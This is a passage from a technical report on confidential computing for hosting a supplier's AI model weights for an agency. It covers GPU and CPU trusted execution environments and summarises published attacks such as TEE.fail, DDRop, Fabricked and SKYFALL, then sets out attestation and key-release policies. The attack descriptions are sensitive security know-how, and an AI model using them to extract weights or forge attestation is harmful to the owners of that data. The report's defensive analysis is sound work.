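An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the agency's 400 gigabytes of weights would fill five of them and leave no room for the KV cache. According to Asad and Grunseid, a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the agency would need at least three. The GPUs therefore have to pass data to each other, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

With Hopper, a confidential virtual machine could at first use only one GPU. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe mode, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs. Other customers can't access the links between GPUs because they don't share the server. Someone who physically tapped those links could read intermediate results, and the earlier evidence on stolen activations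 and gradients suggests that these would reveal text.

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink, but software support came later. The white paper of August 2025 described encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs, while the release notes from that month listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the feature for servers with eight B200s or eight B300s, a later Blackwell model.

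The agency could avoid these links for inference by compressing the model to four bits per weight. The weights would then take up about 100 gigabytes and fit on one B200, with space left for the KV cache. The agency would have to check that the compressed model still answers well enough. Fine-tuning also needs memory for gradients and other training data, so it is more likely to need several GPUs.

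### Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU

Some AI accelerators lack a confidential mode, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider connecting one of these to a TEE on the CPU. In one version, hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can communicate with the accelerator. In the other, the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE, so the accelerator assigned to it is inside the boundary.

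Either version can keep out other tenants and perhaps a dishonest administrator. But data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, so a PCIe analyser could record the supplier's weights as they load. The accelerator's debugging tools may also be on, and it can't sign a report proving what firmware it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the approach "is not airtight" and needs further protections, such as memory encryption and isolation within the accelerator.

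Native support is better for both parties in the example. It also allows the accelerator to obtain the decryption key itself, so that the CPU only passes along encrypted files. The software on the CPU then never handles the decrypted weights, so it doesn't need a TEE. In NVIDIA's design, the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so both need protection.

### Giving a device direct access to private memory

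Bounce buffers are needed because TDX and SEV-SNP normally prevent devices from accessing private memory. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), makes an exception for devices that a virtual machine trusts. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and configuration, the device locks that configuration, and the CPU then lets the device read and write private pages directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. Intel's implementation is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

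Giving the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's private memory removes the bounce buffer, the extra copying and the software encryption on the CPU. But the bounce buffer also limits a malicious GPU to the shared pages, which contain only what the virtual machine sends. Without it, a faulty or compromised device could read or damage other private data, so attestation of the device becomes more important.

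The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards. Intel said its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but that operating systems and devices probably wouldn't be ready until later in 2025. Asad and Grunseid's paper of June 2026 still describes bounce buffers on a server with Xeon 6 processors and eight B200s. A buyer who wants direct access should ask to see it working on the exact combination of hardware and software on offer.

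### What is available in late 2026

Blackwell is currently the safest choice for the agency, because NVIDIA has published supported configurations for it and outsiders have used them. Availability still varies by processor. Verda lists confidential machines with several B200s as available with AMD processors but "coming soon" with Intel TDX. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its design for confidential containers, requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to one virtual machine. A related template, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, rules out splitting a GPU between users. The agency should therefore expect to reserve whole servers.

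NVIDIA announced the next generation, Rubin, in January 2026. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), partners were to start selling it in the second half of the year. VentureBeat reports that the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every bus between its processors. This does not establish whether the GPUs also encrypt their HBM. A full rack is far more than the agency needs for one model of this size.

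NVIDIA currently documents three ways to run its protected hardware, and the choice affects the supplier most. In "bare-metal" mode, the tenant controls the entire machine and doesn't have to trust the company that owns it, but NVIDIA states that the tenant's own host software and administrators remain trusted. If the agency were the tenant, its administrators could access the supplier's weights, which the agency chose confidential hardware partly to prevent. A confidential virtual machine suits both parties better because its security doesn't depend on trusting the host's administrators.

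The other option is confidential containers, which package an application for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. They need extra care because, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX*, a Kubernetes administrator can run an ordinary command to enter a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. Their system releases keys to an application after checking that application's own measurement, and turns off the features that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. NVIDIA likewise says that protecting containers depends on keeping cluster management separate and enforcing rules on what each workload may do.

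AMD and Google also make AI accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on its CPUs but doesn't by itself make its Instinct GPUs confidential. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Google's own models on its TPUs in a protected environment. Google both owns the models and runs the service, so the service doesn't address the case of a supplier that wants to hide its model from the operator. Before choosing either company's accelerators, the agency should ask for a threat model, a list of supported configurations and a way to verify the device's attestation report, all of which NVIDIA already publishes.

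#### The end of SGX

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX, its older technology for protecting part of a single program, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the Diamond Rapids processors will be the last to include SGX and that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

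This affects TDX users too, because TDX currently relies on SGX for remote attestation. The TDX module produces a report on the virtual machine, and a separate program called the Quoting Enclave signs it. A remote party then verifies the signature using Intel's SGX certification service, as Schambach and colleagues describe. Lenovo Press therefore instructs administrators to enable SGX before using TDX. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need another way to sign these reports. A system the agency buys now can keep using SGX for several years, but its attestation software should be easy to replace.

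### Matching the hardware to the need

| What the buyer needs | Suitable choice | What to check before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from the host for work on a CPU | TDX or SEV-SNP | Current firmware, and SEV-SNP rather than plain SEV |
| Protection from individual cloud staff, while trusting AWS | Nitro | Whether every party accepts AWS in the trusted computing base |
| Inference on one GPU | B200, with the 200-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight | Quality of the compressed model's answers |
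| Inference or fine-tuning on several GPUs | Server with eight B200s or B300s and NVLink encryption | The exact CPU, driver and firmware combination |
| Continued use of Hopper servers | Protected PCIe mode | Physical security of the unencrypted NVLink connections, and restarts to replace keys |
| More than eight GPUs in one protected area | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Delivery date, supported software and treatment of GPU memory |
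| Weights hidden from the buyer's own administrators | Confidential virtual machines, or containers that release keys to a verified application | That the supplier doesn't agree to bare-metal mode by mistake |
| Resistance to laboratory probing | No GPU described here is enough alone | Room access, tamper detection and the maker's written exclusions |
| An accelerator from AMD or Google | One with documented native support | Encrypted links and independent attestation |
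| A replacement for an SGX application | TDX | How much more software the new trusted computing base contains |

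## Physical and firmware attacks that have broken the isolation

Since late 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP in laboratory tests. Some attacks need an interposer between the processor and its memory, and Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop these. Others need only control of the host's software. Most of the recent attacks of this second kind affect AMD, which accepts them as flaws and patches them.

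Many of the attacks tamper with a confidential virtual machine's debug setting, which developers can switch on to let the host read the machine's memory. It should stay off when the machine holds real secrets, because an attacker who turns it on can copy all of that memory with the processor's own debugging commands. Other attacks replace the stored measurement, so that a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describes a harmless program. In the agency's case, the supplier and the agency would both release their keys to the malicious machine, which could then decrypt the weights and the documents.

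### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in small blocks. The ciphertext of each block is C = E(K, a, P), where K is the virtual machine's key, a is the block's physical address and P is the data. Because the address is included, equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertexts. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

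An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext C but can notice when it recurs. Suppose a program uses one block to record whether the current document is secret. The observer always sees one of two ciphertexts at that address. If they learn what one of them means, perhaps by knowing one document's status, they can read every later entry. With more possible values, they can build a dictionary that pairs each ciphertext with its meaning. This is hardest with long, unpredictable data, but cryptographic code repeatedly handles the same small sets of values.

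Unless the operator turns on ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor on an SEV-SNP machine can read a virtual machine's encrypted memory without special equipment. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) had the processor re-encrypt a victim's data at addresses they chose, and recovered cryptographic keys and passwords by comparing the results. Ciphertext hiding, which AMD offers on its Zen 5 server processors, blocks the hypervisor's view but doesn't protect against someone who taps the memory connection.

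### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had built an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, for under $1,000 using second-hand electronics. An earlier study had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The interposer only reads data passing between the processor and memory, and the attacker must also control the host's operating system to make the right data cross that connection.

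The researchers mainly targeted the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. When this program signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and its secret key determines which entries it needs. The researchers could recognise the entries by their ciphertexts, so they could work out the key a few bits at a time by observing the program produce a single signature.

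The machine was fully updated and had Intel's trusted status. The researchers could use its key to sign attestation reports for software running outside a TEE on any computer. They also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the customer relies on the CPU's report to know that the GPU serves their own virtual machine. The researchers forged the CPU's report, presented a GPU report from a different computer, and ran AI software with no protection.

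On AMD's Zen 5, the team recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding enabled. The victim ran OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, whose signing code takes the same time whatever the key is. This prevents attackers from learning the key by measuring timing, but not by observing memory.

TEE.fail builds on WireTap, an attack on SGX by some of the same researchers. WireTap forged the attestation of SGX enclaves with about $1,000 of equipment, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that WireTap applied to third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extends the method to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

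The agency can't rule out TEE.fail by guarding its own servers. An attacker could buy a compatible Intel server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign a false report. If the supplier's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will give the attacker the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those kept in secure places, or verifying where a machine is. A list would suit the agency because it knows which servers it bought. A location check is harder to get right because it must resist an attacker who relays answers from another machine.

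### Stale data and DDRop

TDX and SEV-SNP also lack freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. If an attacker puts an old block back at its original address, or stops a new one from reaching memory, the old block still decrypts to valid data.

Battering RAM exploited this in 2025 with a DDR4 interposer that cost under $50. The interposer made two addresses refer to the same memory cells, so the attacker could replay encrypted data or move it elsewhere. Keysight reports that this gave the researchers full access to the memory of SGX enclaves and let them falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. DDR5 handles commands differently, which makes that trick impractical.

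In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described another attack, which uses an interposer to make a DDR5 memory module discard chosen writes without alerting the processor. The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker can install it in minutes and then run the rest of the attack in software, but must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.

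On TDX, DDRop targeted the tables that map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The TDX module clears each new table before use. DDRop dropped the clearing writes, so the table kept old contents that the attacker had prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any physical address, including the records that hold each virtual machine's debug setting and measurement.

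The researchers first used this access to attack another virtual machine. The victim's record was encrypted under a different key, so the data they wrote over it decrypted to random bits, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on the debug setting. They then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original record. The victim's attestation still looked normal.

They also launched a rogue virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This is the more dangerous result for the agency, because a list of approved processors doesn't help when the interposer is inside an approved server.

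TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode detects tampering with another virtual machine's memory. It prevents the debug attack, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. DDRop also interferes with SEV-SNP, although the team demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks had only read data.

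These interposers can't read weights stored in memory inside an H100's package. But the CPU's virtual machine receives the decryption keys and loads the weights, so an attacker who controls that virtual machine can get the weights without probing the GPU.

### Why server processors gave up stronger protection

Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs avoided deterministic encryption and protected against replayed data, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections to cover as much as 1 terabyte on servers.

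A processor can detect old data by keeping a counter for each block, incrementing it at every write, and storing a tag computed from the data, the address and the counter. An old block fails the check because its tag doesn't match the current count. If the encryption also uses the counter, equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. But an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old block, so the counters need protection too. The usual solution is a tree in which each group of counters has its own counter, up to a small group that never leaves the processor.

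If each 64-byte block of memory has an 8-byte tag and an 8-byte counter, the tags and counters take up 256 gigabytes for every terabyte protected, and the upper levels of the tree add a little more. With eight counters to a group, the tree needs eight levels for 512 megabytes and twelve for a terabyte, so in the worst case one read from a terabyte of protected memory becomes more than a dozen. A real design would have less overhead, because it could use smaller counters and keep recently used ones on the chip, but it would still lose some memory and speed.

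The agency can get this protection only with new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code it can update after sale.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD hasn't promised to fix any of the interposer attacks of 2025. Its response to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), says the attack is outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not mitigating TEE.fail. Intel also calls these attacks out of scope.

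AMD distinguishes attacks by the access they require, even when the damage is similar. It did release firmware for an earlier flaw that let attackers overwrite a virtual machine's memory by falsifying the information memory modules report about themselves. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that on machines with certain non-compliant modules, an attacker could exploit the flaw with software privileges alone. AMD also recommended using modules that lock this information and maintaining good physical security.

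The companies argue that their documents state the exclusion openly and that data centres have guards and locked racks. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. They add that the brief access DDRop needs could come through data-centre staff, tampering before the server goes into service, or an order from police or a government.

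Chuang and colleagues point out that TEE makers expect the operator to keep the machines physically secure, but many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator.

The critics have the better argument when one company controls both the host's software and the server room. That company could carry out DDRop by itself, so excluding physical attacks from the threat model still means trusting it. The makers' position is more reasonable if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, controls the room. The agency would meet that condition in its own building, but the supplier wouldn't. The supplier could ask for sealed racks, tamper detection and the right to inspect the servers.

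DDRop's parts also cost $159, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, and its designers have published the board layout and firmware. The attacker would still probably be an insider, given the access required, and RAND places insiders at SL3. A TDX or SEV-SNP server therefore needs further measures to provide the physical protection that RAND requires at SL4.

### Software attacks on AMD's internal routing

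When an AMD server starts, an on-chip security processor fills in SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. Its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The BIOS and hypervisor can change how this network routes data, even though SEV-SNP treats both as potentially hostile. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, written by the researchers who discovered the attacks, traces several of them to this conflict. If the network misdirects a write, the security processor continues as if the write had arrived. A proof that the security processor's program is correct would miss this if it assumed that writes always reach memory.

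*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a single unauthorised write to the ownership table breaks SEV-SNP on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that support it. The newer attacks corrupt the table, or the security processor's other records, by interfering with the path to memory.

**Fabricked.** *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) made AMD's Infinity Fabric misdirect the security processor's writes during start-up. The BIOS is supposed to lock the routing settings, but a malicious BIOS can leave them open (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The chip then discards the writes that should set up the ownership table, yet reports a successful start. The attack worked every time on Zen 5. It gave the host full access to the memory of confidential virtual machines and forged attestation reports.

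*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows how a hypervisor can misuse the privileges of AMD's security processor. A hypervisor can't change certain internal settings directly, but it can have the security processor move a page of memory. The researchers made the destination overlap with the controls of an internal device, so the security processor overwrote those controls. They used this to disable the check that keeps other devices out of private memory, and then forged attestation and switched on debugging. The exploits took 1 to 25 milliseconds on Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD acknowledged two vulnerabilities.

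**Staleus.** Processor cores keep recent data in caches and write it to main memory later. Normally the chip checks the caches whenever the security processor uses memory, so that the cores and the security processor see the same data. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that the hypervisor could turn off this check. The security processor then read outdated values, and data from the caches later overwrote its changes. The researchers enabled debugging on a virtual machine that had passed attestation, inserted their own code and biased its random number generator, which programs use to create keys. They confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. According to the project's page, *Staleus* (2026), AMD agreed that the attack was in scope and issued an advisory.

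**Mior** sends the security processor's start-up writes to an attacker-controlled device, such as a graphics card. The researchers believe that the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the device can return the expected values. Part of the real ownership table stays empty, so the hypervisor can rewrite it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 processor. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but didn't test them. The attacker must control the BIOS and hypervisor as well as the device. The device is probably the easiest of the three to obtain, because an AI server has many GPUs.

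#### Patches and how to check them

AMD had patches for Fabricked before the attack became public. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, lists fixes for its main Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors, released in November and December 2025. It also gives the minimum firmware version to require in an attestation report, such as version 5 for the Zen 5 EPYC 9005 series. The agency should make its key service enforce these minimums and raise them when new fixes come out.

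Those fixes don't stop Mior, a separate flaw. AMD lists security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, but planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers only in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's BIOS update.

A version check also works only if the version the machine reports is accurate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors. The processors derive these keys from the seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed could sign a report with any version number. The agency would do better to exclude Milan machines altogether.

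### SKYFALL and flaws in Intel's firmware

SKYFALL, published in November 2026, reads data left in the processor's caches without changing the routing. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, an AMD processor has already loaded some of the machine's saved state into a cache, and it doesn't clear this data properly. The attack builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025, which used small timing differences to infer protected data. According to the paper, it gets past AMD's fixes for those attacks by exploiting how the processor predicts where data is in its cache.

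The team recovered register values (the numbers a processor is working on at a given moment) and a disk-encryption key from a test machine, which it had modified to pause while the key was in the registers. In a real attack, the hypervisor would have to step through the program until the key appeared, which existing tools can do. A stolen disk key could expose the agency's stored documents or checkpoints. AMD lists microcode for SKYFALL dated 12 August and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

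Another AMD flaw, StackWarp, affects Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it lets a malicious host run code inside a confidential virtual machine by interfering with how the machine keeps track of its running program.

Staleus doesn't apply to TDX or Arm CCA because they don't rely on a separate security processor as AMD does. But Intel has had firmware flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how a malicious virtual machine could read the TDX module's memory one bit at a time. The attacker would be another tenant, who doesn't need to control the host. Intel has issued an advisory for the flaw.

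TDX currently looks like the safer choice if the agency is mainly worried about a compromised host, although the difference may partly reflect where researchers have looked. It is less reassuring against an insider with rack access, because DDRop's most complete results are against TDX. With either product, the agency needs to install patches promptly and control who can open the servers.

| Attack | Access needed | Remedy | Remaining risk for the agency and supplier |
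|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Don't accept attestation from SGX machines with DDR4 | Newer processors have the same weakness |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4 memory, and control of the host | Use DDR5 servers | DDRop exploits missing freshness on DDR5 |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5 memory, and control of that machine's host | Release keys only to listed processors, and guard those machines | An insider could extract keys from a listed machine |
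| DDRop | One short visit, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Inspect servers on arrival, seal them and detect tampering; use TDX's cryptographic integrity mode | A rogue virtual machine could pass attestation and receive both parties' keys |
| Fabricked | Control of the BIOS and hypervisor | Install AMD's firmware and require the minimum version before key release | Related flaws, such as Mior, need their own fixes |
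| BreakFAST | Control of the hypervisor | Get the server maker to confirm fixes for CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 | On an unpatched machine, the host could read the documents and weights |
| Staleus | Control of the hypervisor | Get the server maker to confirm a fix for CVE-2025-54509 | On an unpatched machine, the host could take over after attestation and key release |
| Mior | Control of the BIOS, the hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card | Install both the security firmware and the BIOS update | The server stays exposed until its maker delivers the BIOS update |
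| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | Install the microcode and the BIOS update | Keys stolen before the update would still open old copies of encrypted files |

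## Checking a machine before releasing keys or data to it

The agency's key service can reject an unpatched or unfamiliar server only if it can check what the server is running without relying on the operator. Remote attestation provides that information in a report. The report is useful only if the checker has the expected measurements to compare it with, and if the machine that produced the report is the one that receives the data.

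### From challenge to key

Besides attesters, verifiers and relying parties, the IETF architecture in RFC 9334 defines endorsers and reference value providers. In the example, the attester is the confidential virtual machine with its GPUs. The chip makers are endorsers because they vouch for the hardware with certificates. The agency and the supplier jointly act as the reference value provider by listing the measurements that approved software should produce. Their key services are the relying parties. Each key service should use its own verifier, since whoever controls a verifier can approve any machine.

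1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh random number n, called a nonce. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, explains why the attester mustn't choose it: a machine could prepare a report while it was in a good state and present it after the state had changed.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware has already hashed the virtual machine's initial contents. On TDX, software then adds each later component c to a running measurement, M′ = H(M ‖ H(c)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing any component, or the order of loading, changes the final result. SEV-SNP measures only the launch, so the start-up firmware has to contain hashes of the operating system and its settings. Otherwise a verifier would approve the firmware and learn nothing about what it loaded.
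3. **Signature.** The virtual machine generates a key pair and places H(n ‖ pk), where pk is the public key, in a field reserved for its own data. The hardware signs this field together with the measurements, firmware versions and debug setting.
4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, follows the chain up to the maker's root certificate, and looks for revoked certificates.
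5. **Comparison.** The verifier recomputes H(n ‖ pk) and compares the other contents with the reference values.
6. **Decision.** The verifier applies its policy and signs the result.
7. **Key release.** The key service encrypts the decryption key under pk and sends it to the virtual machine.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware signs whatever the virtual machine puts in its own field of the report, without interpreting it. A valid report therefore shows which public key the virtual machine supplied, but not that the private key is secret or was generated with proper randomness. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, returned poor random numbers while signalling success.

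The verifier can also have bugs. Each chip maker uses its own report format, and standard verifiers parse these formats with ordinary native code, so a flaw in the parser for one platform can compromise checks for all of them. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) runs each parser in a sandbox and includes the parser's hash in the signed result. The agency has one kind of server, so it can reduce the risk by removing the parsers it doesn't need.

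### Combining the CPU and GPU reports

A server with eight GPUs produces nine attestation reports, one from the CPU and one from each GPU. Valid signatures on all nine don't show that the chips are working together, so the audited software in the virtual machine has to establish that. When it opens an encrypted session with a GPU, it must check that the GPU's report comes from the device at the other end of the session, and must send no data otherwise. The CPU's report attests to this software, and therefore to the check.

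The virtual machine can also give the verifier a record of which GPUs it accepted. It requests each GPU report with a challenge derived from n, hashes the reports to get G₁ to G₈, and places

H(n ‖ pk ‖ G₁ ‖ … ‖ G₈)

in the CPU's report. The verifier recomputes this value from all nine reports, so nobody can swap one afterwards. The scheme still fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's report, as in TEE.fail.

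### Connecting a hash to a program

A measurement is a 48-byte hash, which doesn't reveal what software it represents. To find out, the agency must obtain the source code, build it, and get the same hash. Ordinary builds often fail this test because the tools insert timestamps, process files in a different order, or download newer versions of libraries. A reproducible build keeps all of these constant, so that two organisations working separately produce identical files. The agency and supplier should also fix the virtual machine's configuration, because settings such as the number of virtual processors on SEV-SNP affect the measurement.

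NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its GPU firmware, so the agency can't rebuild the firmware and has to rely on the reference values NVIDIA signs.

Containers add another layer to check. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Trustee, an open-source verifier, shows a container policy only as a hash. Their version reads the policy and lists the container images and commands it permits and whether debugging is on. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a container allows remote commands, without knowing the hash of every acceptable policy.

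Reproducible builds don't stop a supplier from giving one customer a special version, but a transparency log makes this visible. The log is an append-only list of every approved release, arranged as a tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only the root hash remains, and signs it. To prove that a release is among n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. The verifier combines them with the release's own hash and checks that the result matches the root.

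The operator can similarly prove that a new root extends an old one, so it can't delete an entry without detection. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent witnesses should compare the roots and countersign them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, also relies on software transparency, according to Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The agency's program may be too sensitive for a public log, but the agency and supplier can each keep a copy of a private one.

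### A release policy for the agency

Suppose the agency buys AMD EPYC 9005 servers with eight B200 GPUs each. Both key services could apply the rules below. The time limits are reasonable starting points.

| What the verifier checks | Rule for releasing a key |
|---|---|
| Challenge | Matches a number issued in the last five minutes; an empty or missing field means refusal |
| Chip identity | The report's signing key is on the list of enrolled servers |
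| CPU firmware | At or above AMD's current minimum, which was version 5 after Fabricked |
| CPU settings | Debug mode off, migration to other machines off, ciphertext hiding on |
| Software | The measurement is in the log and on the list of approved versions |
| GPUs | Eight B200s in confidential mode, with developer mode off and firmware matching NVIDIA's reference values |
| Certificates | None revoked, according to lists less than 24 hours old |
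| Policy | Signed by both the agency and the supplier |

The rule about empty fields addresses a flaw found in real software. Cocos AI, an open-source system for confidential AI, published an advisory in August 2026 because its SEV-SNP check could accept a report with that field missing.

The policy covers what runs on the machine, but the model file arrives later and isn't included in the measurement. The audited program should therefore check the file's hash against a list that both parties have signed. This stops anyone from substituting another model, but it doesn't reveal flaws in the supplier's original.

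When AMD releases a fix, the agency takes one server out of service, updates it, enrols it again and returns it to use. Meanwhile, the policy accepts both firmware versions. The agency removes the old version from the policy on a fixed date, after which any server that missed the update stops receiving keys. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the agency should skip the overlap and accept an outage. Software updates work the same way, except that both parties audit and log the new version before adding its measurement to the policy. They should remove the old measurement soon afterwards, or an attacker could start an old version with a known bug and pass attestation.

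Removing a server from the list stops future releases but doesn't recall a key the server already has. The agency has to shut the server down and encrypt its files under a new key. If someone had already broken into the server, the agency must also assume that they copied whatever the server had decrypted.

An attestation report describes the machine at one moment. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) recommends repeating the check during long connections, but acknowledges that the machine's configuration could still change between the check and the use of its result. Repeating the check won't catch every attack either, since the machine attacked with DDRop still produced a normal report.

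### Attested TLS and its failures

The release procedure above delivers a key, but the analysts also need to know that their prompts are going to the checked machine. Attested TLS is meant to assure them of this by adding an attestation report to an encrypted web connection.

In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the client and server exchange temporary public values, gˣ and gʸ, and each computes the shared secret gˣʸ. The server proves its identity by signing a record of the exchange with the private key for its certificate. Both sides then derive keys for the application data from gˣʸ and the record.

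#### What the formal analysis tested

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols that send a report in place of the usual certificate. In Intel's RA-TLS, the server prepares the report before the connection, while in a draft IETF protocol the client requests a fresh one during the handshake.

The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches every possible run of a protocol for attacks. ProVerif's standard attacker can read, alter and inject any message on the network, but can't break the cryptography. The analysis also covered attackers who obtain the machine's long-term key, its temporary key or an attestation key, and it included weak hash functions and key exchanges. It treated the client and verifier as one party, and assumed that the hardware measured software correctly and that the client had the right reference values.

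The slides for Sardar (2025), *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, give the results:

| Security goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the report | Met | Met |
| The report is fresh | Failed | Met |
| Attestation, temporary and client traffic keys stay protected | Met | Met |
| The client reaches the intended server | Failed | Failed |
| The report belongs to this particular connection | Failed | Failed |
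| Client and server agree on all the details | Failed | Failed |

Some goals allow exceptions. For instance, no protocol can guarantee an unaltered report if the attacker has the attestation key.

The failure to identify the server permits a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the client to a different machine running the same approved software in a TEE, and the client accepts it. The attack is worse if the attacker has stolen an attestation key from any machine, because they can then sign a report for software that copies the analysts' prompts. In a message to the IETF, Sardar recommended using ordinary certificates together with attestation, so that an attacker would have to compromise the intended machine.

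The researchers also tested five changes to the handshake. All five restored server authentication, but none tied the report to the key that encrypts application data.

#### Seven ways to bind a report, and why they failed

A relay attack exploits that remaining gap. The attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine machine, obtains a genuine report and presents it as their own. The client then sends its data to the attacker.

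Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested whether placing connection details in the report could prevent this. Their property is

Client(e, x) ∧ Server(e, y) ⇒ x = y

If a client and a server both associate report e with a connection, they must have the same secret for that connection. The researchers tested three secrets: gˣʸ, the key for the later handshake messages, and the key for application data. They tried seven bindings, and ProVerif found all of them insecure.

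| Value in the report | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate attestation nonce | Tested as a candidate |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | Tested as a candidate |
| Server's temporary public key | Tested as a candidate |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Tested as a candidate |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept, Meta's revised design |
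| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | A version of the IETF draft |

The report can't contain evidence of the key for application data because the server sends the report partway through the handshake, before that key exists. The key depends on messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake.

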